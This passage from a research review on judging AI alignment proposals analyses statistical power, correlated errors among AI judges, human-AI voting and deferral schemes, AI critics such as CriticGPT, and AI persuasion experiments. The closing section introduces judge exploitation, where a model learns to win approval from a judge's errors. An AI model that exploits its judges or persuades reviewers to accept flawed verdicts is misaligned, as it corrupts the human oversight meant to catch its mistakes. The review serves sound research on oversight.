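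The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The two products in the middle measure how much individual verdicts vary. Because the difference is squared, detecting a gap of 5 points instead of 10 would take roughly four times as many people.

Two conditions of 370 people each would total about 740, more than took part in all five conditions of this experiment. With 127 people in the human groups and 105 in the hybrid rooms, the experiment had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 10-point difference in final accuracy. The difference would have to be around 18 points for that chance to reach 80%. The lack of a significant benefit in the hybrid rooms is therefore weak evidence that they have no benefit.

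Carro and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed at least 200 people across all the conditions. But the calculation was for detecting whether the protocol's effect depended on people's prior beliefs, and it assumed a medium-sized effect. In a comparison of two conditions, an effect of that size would be a difference of about 25 percentage points, which few people would expect from three short turns of conversation.

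The figure of 370 also assumes that verdicts are independent, which isn't true of people who have just talked to one another. With groups of three and a correlation of 0.2 between members' verdicts, the human condition needs 1.4 times as many people, or about 520. Using each person's answer before deliberation in the comparison could reduce the number needed, because it removes some of the variation between people.

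It is much easier to run many trials with AI judges than with human judges. Elasky and colleagues tested each of the two pairs that showed no benefit on almost 1,000 programming problems, enough to detect differences of 3 to 5 points. A study of hybrid panels could use AI-only trials to choose the models and the format, and use human participants only for the comparison that needs them.

A study of alignment proposals would need many proposals with known flaws, as well as more participants. If 370 people all reviewed the same ten proposals, researchers would learn fairly precisely how well people judge those ten, but not how well they would judge others, because some proposals have obvious flaws and some have subtle ones. Researchers would also have to collect group verdicts for the hybrid panels and for each of the baselines described earlier, all on the same proposals and with no induced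 beliefs.

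## Combining human and AI verdicts without discussion

A laboratory can collect verdicts from human and AI judges separately and combine them by a fixed rule. This takes less work than deliberation and prevents judges from talking each other out of correct answers. But a combined verdict is better than a single one only if the judges make different mistakes, and AI judges often make the same ones.

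### What a majority vote adds

Suppose three judges are each right 65% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 ≈ 0.27 + 0.44 ≈ 0.72.

Voting adds about 7 percentage points. Suppose instead that one judge is a person and the other two are AI judges that always agree. The AI judges decide every vote, so the panel is right 65% of the time, the same as either AI judge alone. Replacing the person with someone who is right 95% of the time would not make the panel more accurate.

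Real AI judges sometimes disagree. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If the person's errors are independent of the AI judges' errors, the panel's accuracy is about 0.718 − 0.068ρ. The person casts the deciding vote only when the AI judges split, which happens in a fraction 0.455 × (1 − ρ) of cases, or about one case in 44 when ρ is 0.95.

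Copies of one model can be that similar. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 copies and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of MiniMax copies. A laboratory that puts two copies of a model on a panel with a person should count them as one vote.

A panel of one person and one model ties whenever the two disagree. Breaking ties with a coin flip brings the accuracy back to 65%. To do better, the panel needs either a third judge who makes different mistakes or a way to tell which of the two is more likely to be right in a particular case.

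Weighted voting can help if someone knows how reliable each judge is. For independent judges answering a yes-or-no question, the best weight for a judge with accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A person who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and an AI judge who is right 65% of the time gets 0.62. A panel of one such person and two such AI judges always reaches the person's verdict, because the person outweighs both AI judges combined. It is right 80% of the time, compared with 79% if all three votes counted equally. Without a track record, a panel can use stated confidence instead, as the voting groups formed by Carro and colleagues did, but this works only if confident judges are right more often.

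### How many votes a mixed panel is worth

Choosing models from different developers reduces the problem less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 2.6.

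The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single model on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, independent judges with the same individual error rates reached about 94%. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even though Kohli let them use the correct answers. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

By the same measure, people had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the study's three sets of questions. This comparison is biased in people's favor because the answer most people gave was counted as correct, so a mistake shared by most people would not count as an error.

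Other studies also find that different models share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and the shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training runs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more errors. Combining the verdicts of several models may therefore help less as the models improve.

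Alignment proposals are partly predictions, so evidence from forecasting is relevant. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. This measure exaggerates the models' similarity, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief.

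Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on whether a person adds an independent vote, in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, many of which involved spotting deception or unsafe actions by AI systems. The errors of a three-person committee had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's errors, while the errors of two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60 with each other. By Kohli's formula, a panel with one such committee and both models would be worth about 1.5 independent votes, with the people adding much less than one full vote.

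### A crowd of people and models

Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, tested mixed groups of people and models on news headlines. Half the headlines were genuine, and the rest had their demographic groups swapped, so a headline reporting that men felt better off than women might become the opposite. Eighteen models rated how likely each headline was to be real, and Abels and Lenaerts combined these ratings with ratings people had given in an earlier experiment.

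The statistic Q measures how similar two judges are. It is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 at its maximum. In the study, Q averaged 0.86 between models, 0.39 between people and 0.55 in mixed groups. A low value doesn't always mean useful diversity, because someone who guesses at random also makes independent errors. Individuals averaged only 55% accuracy on this task, so some of the difference between people probably came from guessing.

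The table shows the accuracy of groups of eight in which the models were those with the best scores on a general knowledge benchmark.

| Rule for combining ratings | People (%) | Models (%) | Mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 61.1 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| One weight per judge | 67.1 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| Separate weights for each topic | 74.9 | 75.2 | 81.3 |

Mixed groups did best under every rule, but their simple average was worse than GPT-4o alone, which scored 72.1%. With models picked at random, the simple average of a mixed group scored 64.1%, slightly below the 65.2% of a models-only group. Adding people helped most when the rule could learn whose verdicts to rely on for headlines about age, ethnicity or gender.

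Learning those weights required headlines with known answers. A laboratory has no similar record of who was right about past alignment proposals. It could build one from proposals with planted flaws, though weights learned from that record might not transfer to real proposals.

### Handing over the cases an AI system finds hard

Another option is to let the AI system decide when it is confident and ask people about the rest. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by checking the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid answers that matched the most common verdict.

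When confidence was 62% or lower, a majority of human raters decided instead. This happened for 280 sentences. The gain from handing cases over is the share handed over multiplied by how much better people do on those cases. People were right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences and the fact-checker on 60.5%, so the gain was

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points.

Combining the verdicts raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI system alone to 89.3%. Deciding every case by human majority gave 80.6%. The researchers chose the threshold from among those that worked best on the same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

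They then tested nine kinds of AI help for the people judging the uncertain sentences. People relied too much on the fact-checker when they saw its verdict with either its reasoning and evidence or its confidence. On sentences it had got wrong, they did worse than people with no help. Showing the verdict alone caused no statistically significant harm. Showing two opposing cases, as in a one-round debate, neither misled people nor helped them.

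A list of search results and quoted evidence, with no verdict, helped people most. It raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, without lowering it on the others. When people with this help decided the uncertain cases, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

By a later round, the raters had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer improved their judgments of the uncertain sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence made those judgments worse. Handing over uncertain cases still worked, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%.

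### When confidence is no guide

Two follow-up studies led by Jain found little or no gain on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used exam questions, reading comprehension, fact-checking and deception detection. Handing cases over to humans raised accuracy from 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone to 69.3%, a difference far too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

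One reason is that the model's confidence often didn't indicate whether it was wrong. A standard measure of this is the chance that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. On the deception tasks that chance was about 50%, so picking cases by the model's confidence was no better than picking them at random.

Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement on safety-related tasks but no reliable way to achieve it. Committees of people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to trust would reach 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best-scoring rule for each one, the average result was 0.3 points below the better party alone.

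They also found that AI help made people's mistakes more like the model's. When people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, their accuracy on items Sonnet had got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Another method, in which Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of the answers, produced a similar fall. The comparison was observational, so the help may not be the only cause. But a lab that wants a person's vote to correct a model's mistakes should collect it before the person sees the model's answer.

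### Simple selection and the wider evidence

An even simpler method is to choose the best single answer. *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) compared four ways of choosing among five small models' draft answers to 270 questions. In the simplest, GPT-4o read all five drafts and picked one. The others used a blind ranking, a scoring rubric, or a debate in which an AI agent defended each draft. GPT-4o then judged the chosen answers. Its own direct pick won 82.5% of the time, and the debate's pick won 13.8%.

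This is weaker evidence against deliberation than it appears. GPT-4o both selected the baseline answers and judged the contest, so it may have just favored the same answers again. The ranking and the rubric relied on the weaker GPT-4o-mini. No people took part, and the second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with GPT-4o in only 68% of cases. Kaushal and Singh also describe comparisons between pairs, but the four win rates add up to 100%, as they would if all four methods competed at once.

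*SLMJury* (2026) avoids some of these problems because it scored AI judges on whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones. The best three-judge jury was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%. No debate among the judges did better than its strongest member. For questions of this kind, a laboratory can use one good AI judge instead of a panel, but it needs known answers to identify that judge.

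The general evidence on people working with AI systems is similar. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed more than 100 experiments. On average, the combinations did worse than the person or the AI system alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them helped when people were better than the AI system and hurt when the AI system was better.

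The same researchers have since published *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the review that covers 420 papers and is limited to generative AI. Human-AI combinations did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most experiments didn't test the AI system alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

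Picking the better party after seeing the scores introduces a bias that could explain part of the shortfall. The update also covers people and AI systems working together on a task instead of voting separately. It found better results where they divided up the work, though the researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test.

### Pooling objections to an alignment proposal

Handing cases to people only when a model's confidence is low seems poorly suited to alignment proposals. Suppose a model answers 50 times that the honesty plan would work, because it overlooks the same rater mistakes every time. Its measured confidence is 100%, so no person sees the case. Correcting the confidence scores would require a set of similar proposals whose outcomes are known. This method is most useful for sorting thousands of small judgments, but a laboratory deciding on a few major plans can have people review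 all of them.

Voting has a different weakness because it discards the reasons behind each verdict. If the panel in the earlier example had voted before the discussion, Dana and Model A would have outvoted Model B and accepted the honesty plan. Model B's objection, that the same raters had marked both the training answers and the test, would have been lost. If the panel had collected objections instead, this one would have been recorded for someone to examine.

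Listing every reviewer's objections also catches more flaws than taking a majority vote. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a fatal flaw. At least two notice it only 22% of the time, so a majority vote usually misses it. At least one notices it 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of the time, and one reviewer is enough to put it on the list.

If two of the reviewers are identical AI judges, the vote catches the flaw 30% of the time whatever the person does. A pooled list catches it 51% of the time, because the person can still add what the models missed. Ten copies of a model that raise the same objection add one item to the list, so they can't outvote anyone.

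Medical diagnosis is a partial analogy, since doctors often consider several possible causes before settling on one. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), single models had the right diagnosis among their top five suggestions in 59.0% of cases on average. Merging the ranked lists of three models raised this to 75.3%, still counting only the top five. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups combining people and AI systems did best on written medical cases. But each of those cases has a correct diagnosis, while an alignment proposal may have several serious flaws or none.

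Some evidence suggests that people and models would raise different objections. On one of the deception tasks studied by Xu and colleagues, people detected attempts at social manipulation, while the model detected technical threats. On another, people detected signs that resembled everyday fraud, and the model detected sabotage hidden in routine operations. These observations come from a qualitative reading of the errors on two datasets, and the participants weren't experts.

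Pooling also collects mistaken objections. If each of three reviewers independently has a 40% chance of raising at least one mistaken objection to a sound plan, a rule that rejects any plan with an objection would reject 78% of sound plans. Someone therefore has to check each objection before it counts against the plan.

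## Finding flaws in a proposal: people, AI critics and teams of both

A good reviewer finds the real flaws in a proposal without inventing false ones. A fair comparison of people, AI critics and teams has to count both the real flaws they find and the false ones they raise, because a reviewer can find most of the real flaws by objecting to every sentence, or avoid raising false ones by never objecting.

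### The builder and the breaker

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a game to look for flaws. The paper considers a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A system that chooses actions by how good the predictions look might tamper with the cameras. The model may have information about the tampering, and the problem is how to train it to report that information to people.

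At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" tries to construct a counterexample, a case in which the strategy would work badly. If the breaker succeeds, the builder has to come up with something better.

Suppose the builder proposes the honesty plan, and the breaker describes a model that gives whatever answers the raters will accept. The builder then restricts training to questions that the raters always get right, which removes the reward for false answers. But the breaker can keep the same counterexample, because the honest model and the rater-pleasing model would both earn 100 good marks on 100 such questions, and training would not select between them. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the same problem and compares the outcome to a coin flip.

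A specific counterexample is easier to check than a general worry about bias. But it shows only that a plan could fail, not how likely failure is, and if the case could never occur in practice, the flaw isn't real. If the breaker, whose role is to find counterexamples, runs out of ideas, that doesn't show the plan is safe. An AI system could take this role and suggest a hundred cases for a person to check, but this would help only if enough of them could occur in practice.

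### Scoring a review without an answer key

Measuring how good a breaker is requires knowing which flaws the proposal contains. Cox's responders raised many objections, but he had no list of known flaws to score them against.

Planting a flaw in a proposal, as Carlsmith suggests, is the most direct solution. The result depends on who planted it, because planted flaws may be easier or harder to spot than accidental ones. Most proposals also have other flaws, so an objection may be right even if it doesn't match the planted flaw.

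Proposals that later research refuted contain naturally occurring flaws. However, the refutation may be in an AI reviewer's training data, and a collection of refuted proposals leaves out undiscovered flaws.

A panel of experts can rate the objections to any proposal, including a new one. Such ratings measure agreement with the experts, who often disagree with one another. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

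Running the proposal replaces opinion with a result, but only for failures that someone can safely produce and measure.

Skill on any of these tests may not carry over to live proposals. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can only predict whether it will, because they can't evaluate the harder work directly.

### CriticGPT

The most useful comparison of people, AI critics and teams on the same material used computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to criticise short programs written by ChatGPT.

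The researchers used two sets of programs. For the first, contractors inserted subtle bugs and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They were also told to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The second set contained bugs that ChatGPT had made and a human rater had already caught. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find.

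The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. In the team condition, they started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Other contractors then compared four critiques at a time without knowing who had written them. They rated each critique on whether it pointed out the known bug, missed any serious problem, or contained a nitpick or an imaginary bug.

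CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than people did. On naturally occurring bugs, teams of people and CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people alone, but not more complete than CriticGPT alone. People alone raised the fewest nitpicks and imaginary bugs, followed by the teams, then CriticGPT, then ChatGPT.

In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only whether the file's path began with those characters, so a file in "/safedir2" would also have passed. CriticGPT caught this security hole, but it also flagged that the program could only read files, although the task didn't mention writing to them. A human editor could improve the critique in seconds by deleting the second comment.

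Longer critiques caught more bugs and also contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled the length by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted human rating + λ × number of comments.

Raising λ gave longer critiques. Teams of people and CriticGPT achieved a better balance than CriticGPT alone did at any setting tested, so adding a person helped. In the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, however, human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

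The overall ratings don't show the same benefit from teaming. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to one written by a person alone in 62.8% of comparisons, and preferred the team's critique in 60.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. They also agreed with one another much more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about which critique was better. This is a reason to test reviewers with planted flaws rather than general ratings of quality.

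In another test, the researchers ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not involving code, that one person had rated "flawless". When it flagged a possible problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of those cases the critique led to a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of this difference reflects selection, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have believed a mistaken critique.

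The critics were much less helpful when people had to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. Contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code, and an early critic gave them no significant help. The researchers had generated many solutions so that they could find wrong ones that people couldn't easily spot, and a single critique usually failed to expose the error. A laboratory that generates many alignment proposals and keeps those its reviewers like best could run into the same problem.

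These models are far weaker than current ones, and the programs were short. A current critic might invent fewer bugs, leaving the human editor less to remove.

### Rating objections instead of proposals

Some objections to alignment proposals are arguments that nobody can test by running code. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people can often agree on whether an argument is good even when they disagree about the conclusion. The researchers collected short positions on topics such as AI safety, ethics and decision theory, along with critiques of each, and experts rated the critiques from 0 to 1.

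"Centrality" is how much the issue under attack matters to the position, and "strength" is how well the attack succeeds. Cooper and colleagues recommend multiplying the two scores, because raters differ in how they divide credit between them. A devastating attack on a side issue might score 0.1 for centrality and 1.0 for strength, for a product of 0.1. Raters also score correctness, clarity and irrelevant material.

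One position is that a moral conclusion can be derived from facts alone, as in this argument: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains a moral claim. But that premise only reports what she believes. The moral claim enters with the second premise, which implies that her moral beliefs are true.

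Three experts gave the mistaken critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its precision. An AI judge like this would accept a false objection to an alignment proposal if it sounded like a familiar philosophical point.

Models have improved since then. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines an expanded version of this dataset with tests of logical consistency and decision theory. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of 100. The estimated ceiling is about 91, because human ratings are noisy. The rating task makes up 60% of the index, and one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the critiques. Much of a model's score therefore depends on how well it matches her judgment, though she and other experts agreed fairly well on the critiques that several of them rated. Epoch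 AI, a research organisation, reports an estimated ceiling for the rating task of about 0.85, measured as a correlation.

AI judges may be most useful for removing bad objections. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that training a model on these expert ratings improved its judgments mainly by helping it recognise weak critiques, many of them written by models. In a team like those that used CriticGPT, such a judge could delete some of the weak critiques before a person saw the list.

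### Choosing between safety research proposals

Judging a whole proposal seems to be harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had generated. One was a plan to measure whether a model that works inside a monitoring system learns to evade it. These proposals are much closer in subject to alignment plans than computer code is. But they were plans for experiments, and the researchers scored their quality as research, so the results don't show who can tell whether an alignment plan would work.

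The researchers turned the most confident judgments into 92 pairs in which one researcher clearly preferred one proposal. Other researchers' scores matched that preference 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models tested, matched it 60% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. If all 19 models had guessed at random, the top score would still be expected to be about 60%. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of real skill.

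Opus 5 scored 51% here, despite leading the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The two tests differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that labs should ask AI judges to rate specific objections rather than pick the better proposal. The models' picks also depended on the order of the proposals, and Gemma had shown a similar order effect when it read debates. Swapping the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points on average.

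TASTE tests discussion between people, but not human-AI teams. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, so two people couldn't raise the measured agreement just by persuading each other.

Among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57%. Baig and colleagues conclude that discussion added something that averaging could not. However, the 9-point rise has a standard error of about 8 points, even if every comparison is independent, and about half of the confident preferences after discussion came from one researcher. Across all levels of confidence, agreement fell from 53% to 49%.

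The recorded discussions help explain why. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal; in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work; and in 6%, both found the text confusing. Talking can clear these up, and an AI assistant might do so faster. But 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weight to qualities like importance and novelty. A discussion can identify these differences without resolving them.

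### AI help for peer reviewers

Conference reviewers look for flaws in research to inform real decisions, and some have tried AI help. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality? (2025)* describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, an AI system sent private comments on how to improve it. More than 20,000 reviews received feedback, which reviewers were free to ignore.

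*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that 27% of reviewers updated their reviews after an AI system commented on them. The updated reviews became 80 words longer, and evaluators found them more informative. The system did not look for flaws in the papers under review, so the longer, clearer reviews may not identify any more real flaws.

The same survey describes a study in which GPT-4 reviewed papers directly. On average, 39% of its points on ICLR papers and 31% on *Nature* journal papers overlapped with a human reviewer's, about as much as two human reviewers' points overlap. Overlap doesn't show that the shared points were right or the others wrong. *Just Ask the Model* cites research finding that AI reviews cover a narrower range of themes than human ones and pay less attention to interpretation and originality. Less attention to interpretation would matter for alignment proposals,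 where interpretation is often the hardest part.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing AI critics with human-AI teams at finding flaws in alignment proposals. None of the studies described here used a safety case either, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case with planted flaws would make a good test.

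### Noticing a flaw without seeing that it matters

In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI systems reviewed their own research. The researchers took the main questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so that the AI agents couldn't look up the answers. One was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when data in tables has changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model credits to write a paper on each, and researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the results.

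The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, but they dropped promising ideas after small tests and drew conclusions that the evidence couldn't support. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions, which could have made them harsher.

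The agents' own AI reviewers had already noticed many of the same faults. For the paper on personas, the human expert and the AI reviewer both objected that the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. But the AI reviewer listed this alongside many minor complaints, and the agent gave them all about equal weight. It usually responded to serious criticism by adding a caveat or narrowing a claim, when it needed to redesign the experiment.

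The AI critic had already listed the right objection, but someone needed to say that it was fatal. A person on a team could plausibly do that, though the study didn't test this arrangement. The study also can't show how well the AI reviewers could tell sound papers from flawed ones, since a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right about both papers.

### When a test can settle the question

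The automated researchers in the study by Chen and colleagues needed much less of this kind of judgment, because benchmark scores showed whether each method worked. The evaluator disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

Chen and colleagues also scored ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The researchers submitted 30 ideas in total, covering seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours.

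That comparison favours the AI agents, because they could keep revising their methods while people submitted each idea once. The scoring also punishes anyone who gets only one attempt. It uses the geometric mean of the gains across benchmarks, so a method that closes half the gap on three benchmarks and none on a fourth scores

(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0)^(1/4) = 0.

An agent can see that a method scored zero and fix it. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities.

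A further experiment tested whether people could help by setting the direction. Thirty runs started from a human idea and 30 from an idea the agents chose, and the two groups performed about equally well. When a problem has a good automatic score, people and AI systems seem to have little reason to deliberate over each method.

People still have to decide what the score should measure. The choice of tests matters because when the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Some failures have no test because nobody has seen them yet, and others might appear only after a system has worked for days. Chen and colleagues contrast their tasks with hard-to-supervise ones, such as overseeing more capable systems and getting a model to reveal what it knows, which is the task ARC's builders and breakers were arguing about. Proposals for such tasks still need deliberation,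 including the claim that the honesty plan would work on a system its raters can't check.

### A scoring sheet for the honesty plan

A researcher could test reviewers on the honesty plan by changing one step in its argument. In the sound version, raters were right on 380 of 400 questions with independently established answers. In the altered version, raters agreed with one another on 380 of 400 questions, and the stated conclusion is that they are right 95% of the time. The flaw is that raters can agree on a wrong answer.

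Each reviewer lists up to four objections, most serious first. Two experts then rate each objection using the scales from Cooper and colleagues. The experts know what the researcher changed but not who wrote the list. The entries below are invented.

| Reviewer's rank | Objection | Correct? | Centrality | Strength | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A more capable model could learn which false answers raters accept | Yes | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
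| 2 | Nobody tested the model after training | No, the proposal reports a test | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 3 | Agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right | Yes, the planted flaw | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 4 | The plan doesn't say how long raters have for each question | Yes, but minor | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

This reviewer found the planted flaw and raised one false objection out of four. The first objection is a real flaw that nobody planted, so scoring only the planted flaw would have left it out. The reviewer also ranked the false objection above the planted flaw. A laboratory with time to investigate only the top two objections would not have reached the one with the highest score.

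Other reviewers should receive the sound version. If they also object that the proposal confuses agreement with accuracy, they are making a stock complaint without reading closely, and the objection counts as a false flaw on the sheet. The sound version still has the weakness described in the first objection, so a reviewer who approves it without comment hasn't done well either.

The researcher can compare people, AI critics and teams across many proposals on the share of planted flaws they find, the share of their objections that are false, and how highly they rank the serious ones. The limit of four objections should apply to all three groups. Otherwise, a group could find more flaws just by writing a longer list, or look more accurate just by writing a shorter one.

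## AI participants that persuade or have a stake in the outcome

Planting flaws in a written proposal can show how well an AI critic finds errors. In a joint review, the AI system also talks to the people who vote, and it could distort their verdict by persuading them even when it is wrong, or by favouring one outcome because the proposal concerns its own model family. Experiments have measured the persuasion risk directly, though not on alignment proposals. The risk of favouritism is harder to measure and partly conjecture.

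### How well AI systems persuade people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

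The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy stances, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control (points) | Further lead of the AI systems (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
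| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Of the people who at first opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. The debaters then had about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI system that had beaten them, but their results did not improve significantly. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control, canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21 pence.

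The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI systems also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

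Both people and AI systems were more persuasive when they made more claims. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. People also had little idea when their partner was wrong. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the partner had made things up.

Policy stances can't be marked right or wrong, so these results don't show how easily an AI system could talk a reviewer out of a correct objection. Alignment researchers may also be harder to persuade, since the AI systems' lead was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue. But a reviewer who receives 37 claims in 14 minutes has only about 23 seconds to check each one.

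A laboratory could limit the length and speed of AI messages. In the hybrid rooms that Carro and colleagues ran, the AI judges could write only 50 words per turn, which is about the length at which AI systems lost their lead over debaters. Few people changed their answers in those rooms, but this is weak evidence of what would happen without a limit. A length limit also has a drawback, because people rated the shorter messages about 12 points lower for strength of argument and for how much they learned.

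Waiting before the vote might also help. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The follow-up doesn't show whether a delay of a few days, which is more realistic for a review, would make much difference.

### Learning to win a judge's approval

Judge exploitation happens when an AI system wins a judge's approval because of the judge's errors rather than by being right. Developers can accidentally train a model to do this. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, they reward answers that an AI judge approves, so training reinforces whatever wins approval, including answers that exploit the judge's errors. The honesty plan has the same weakness with human raters.

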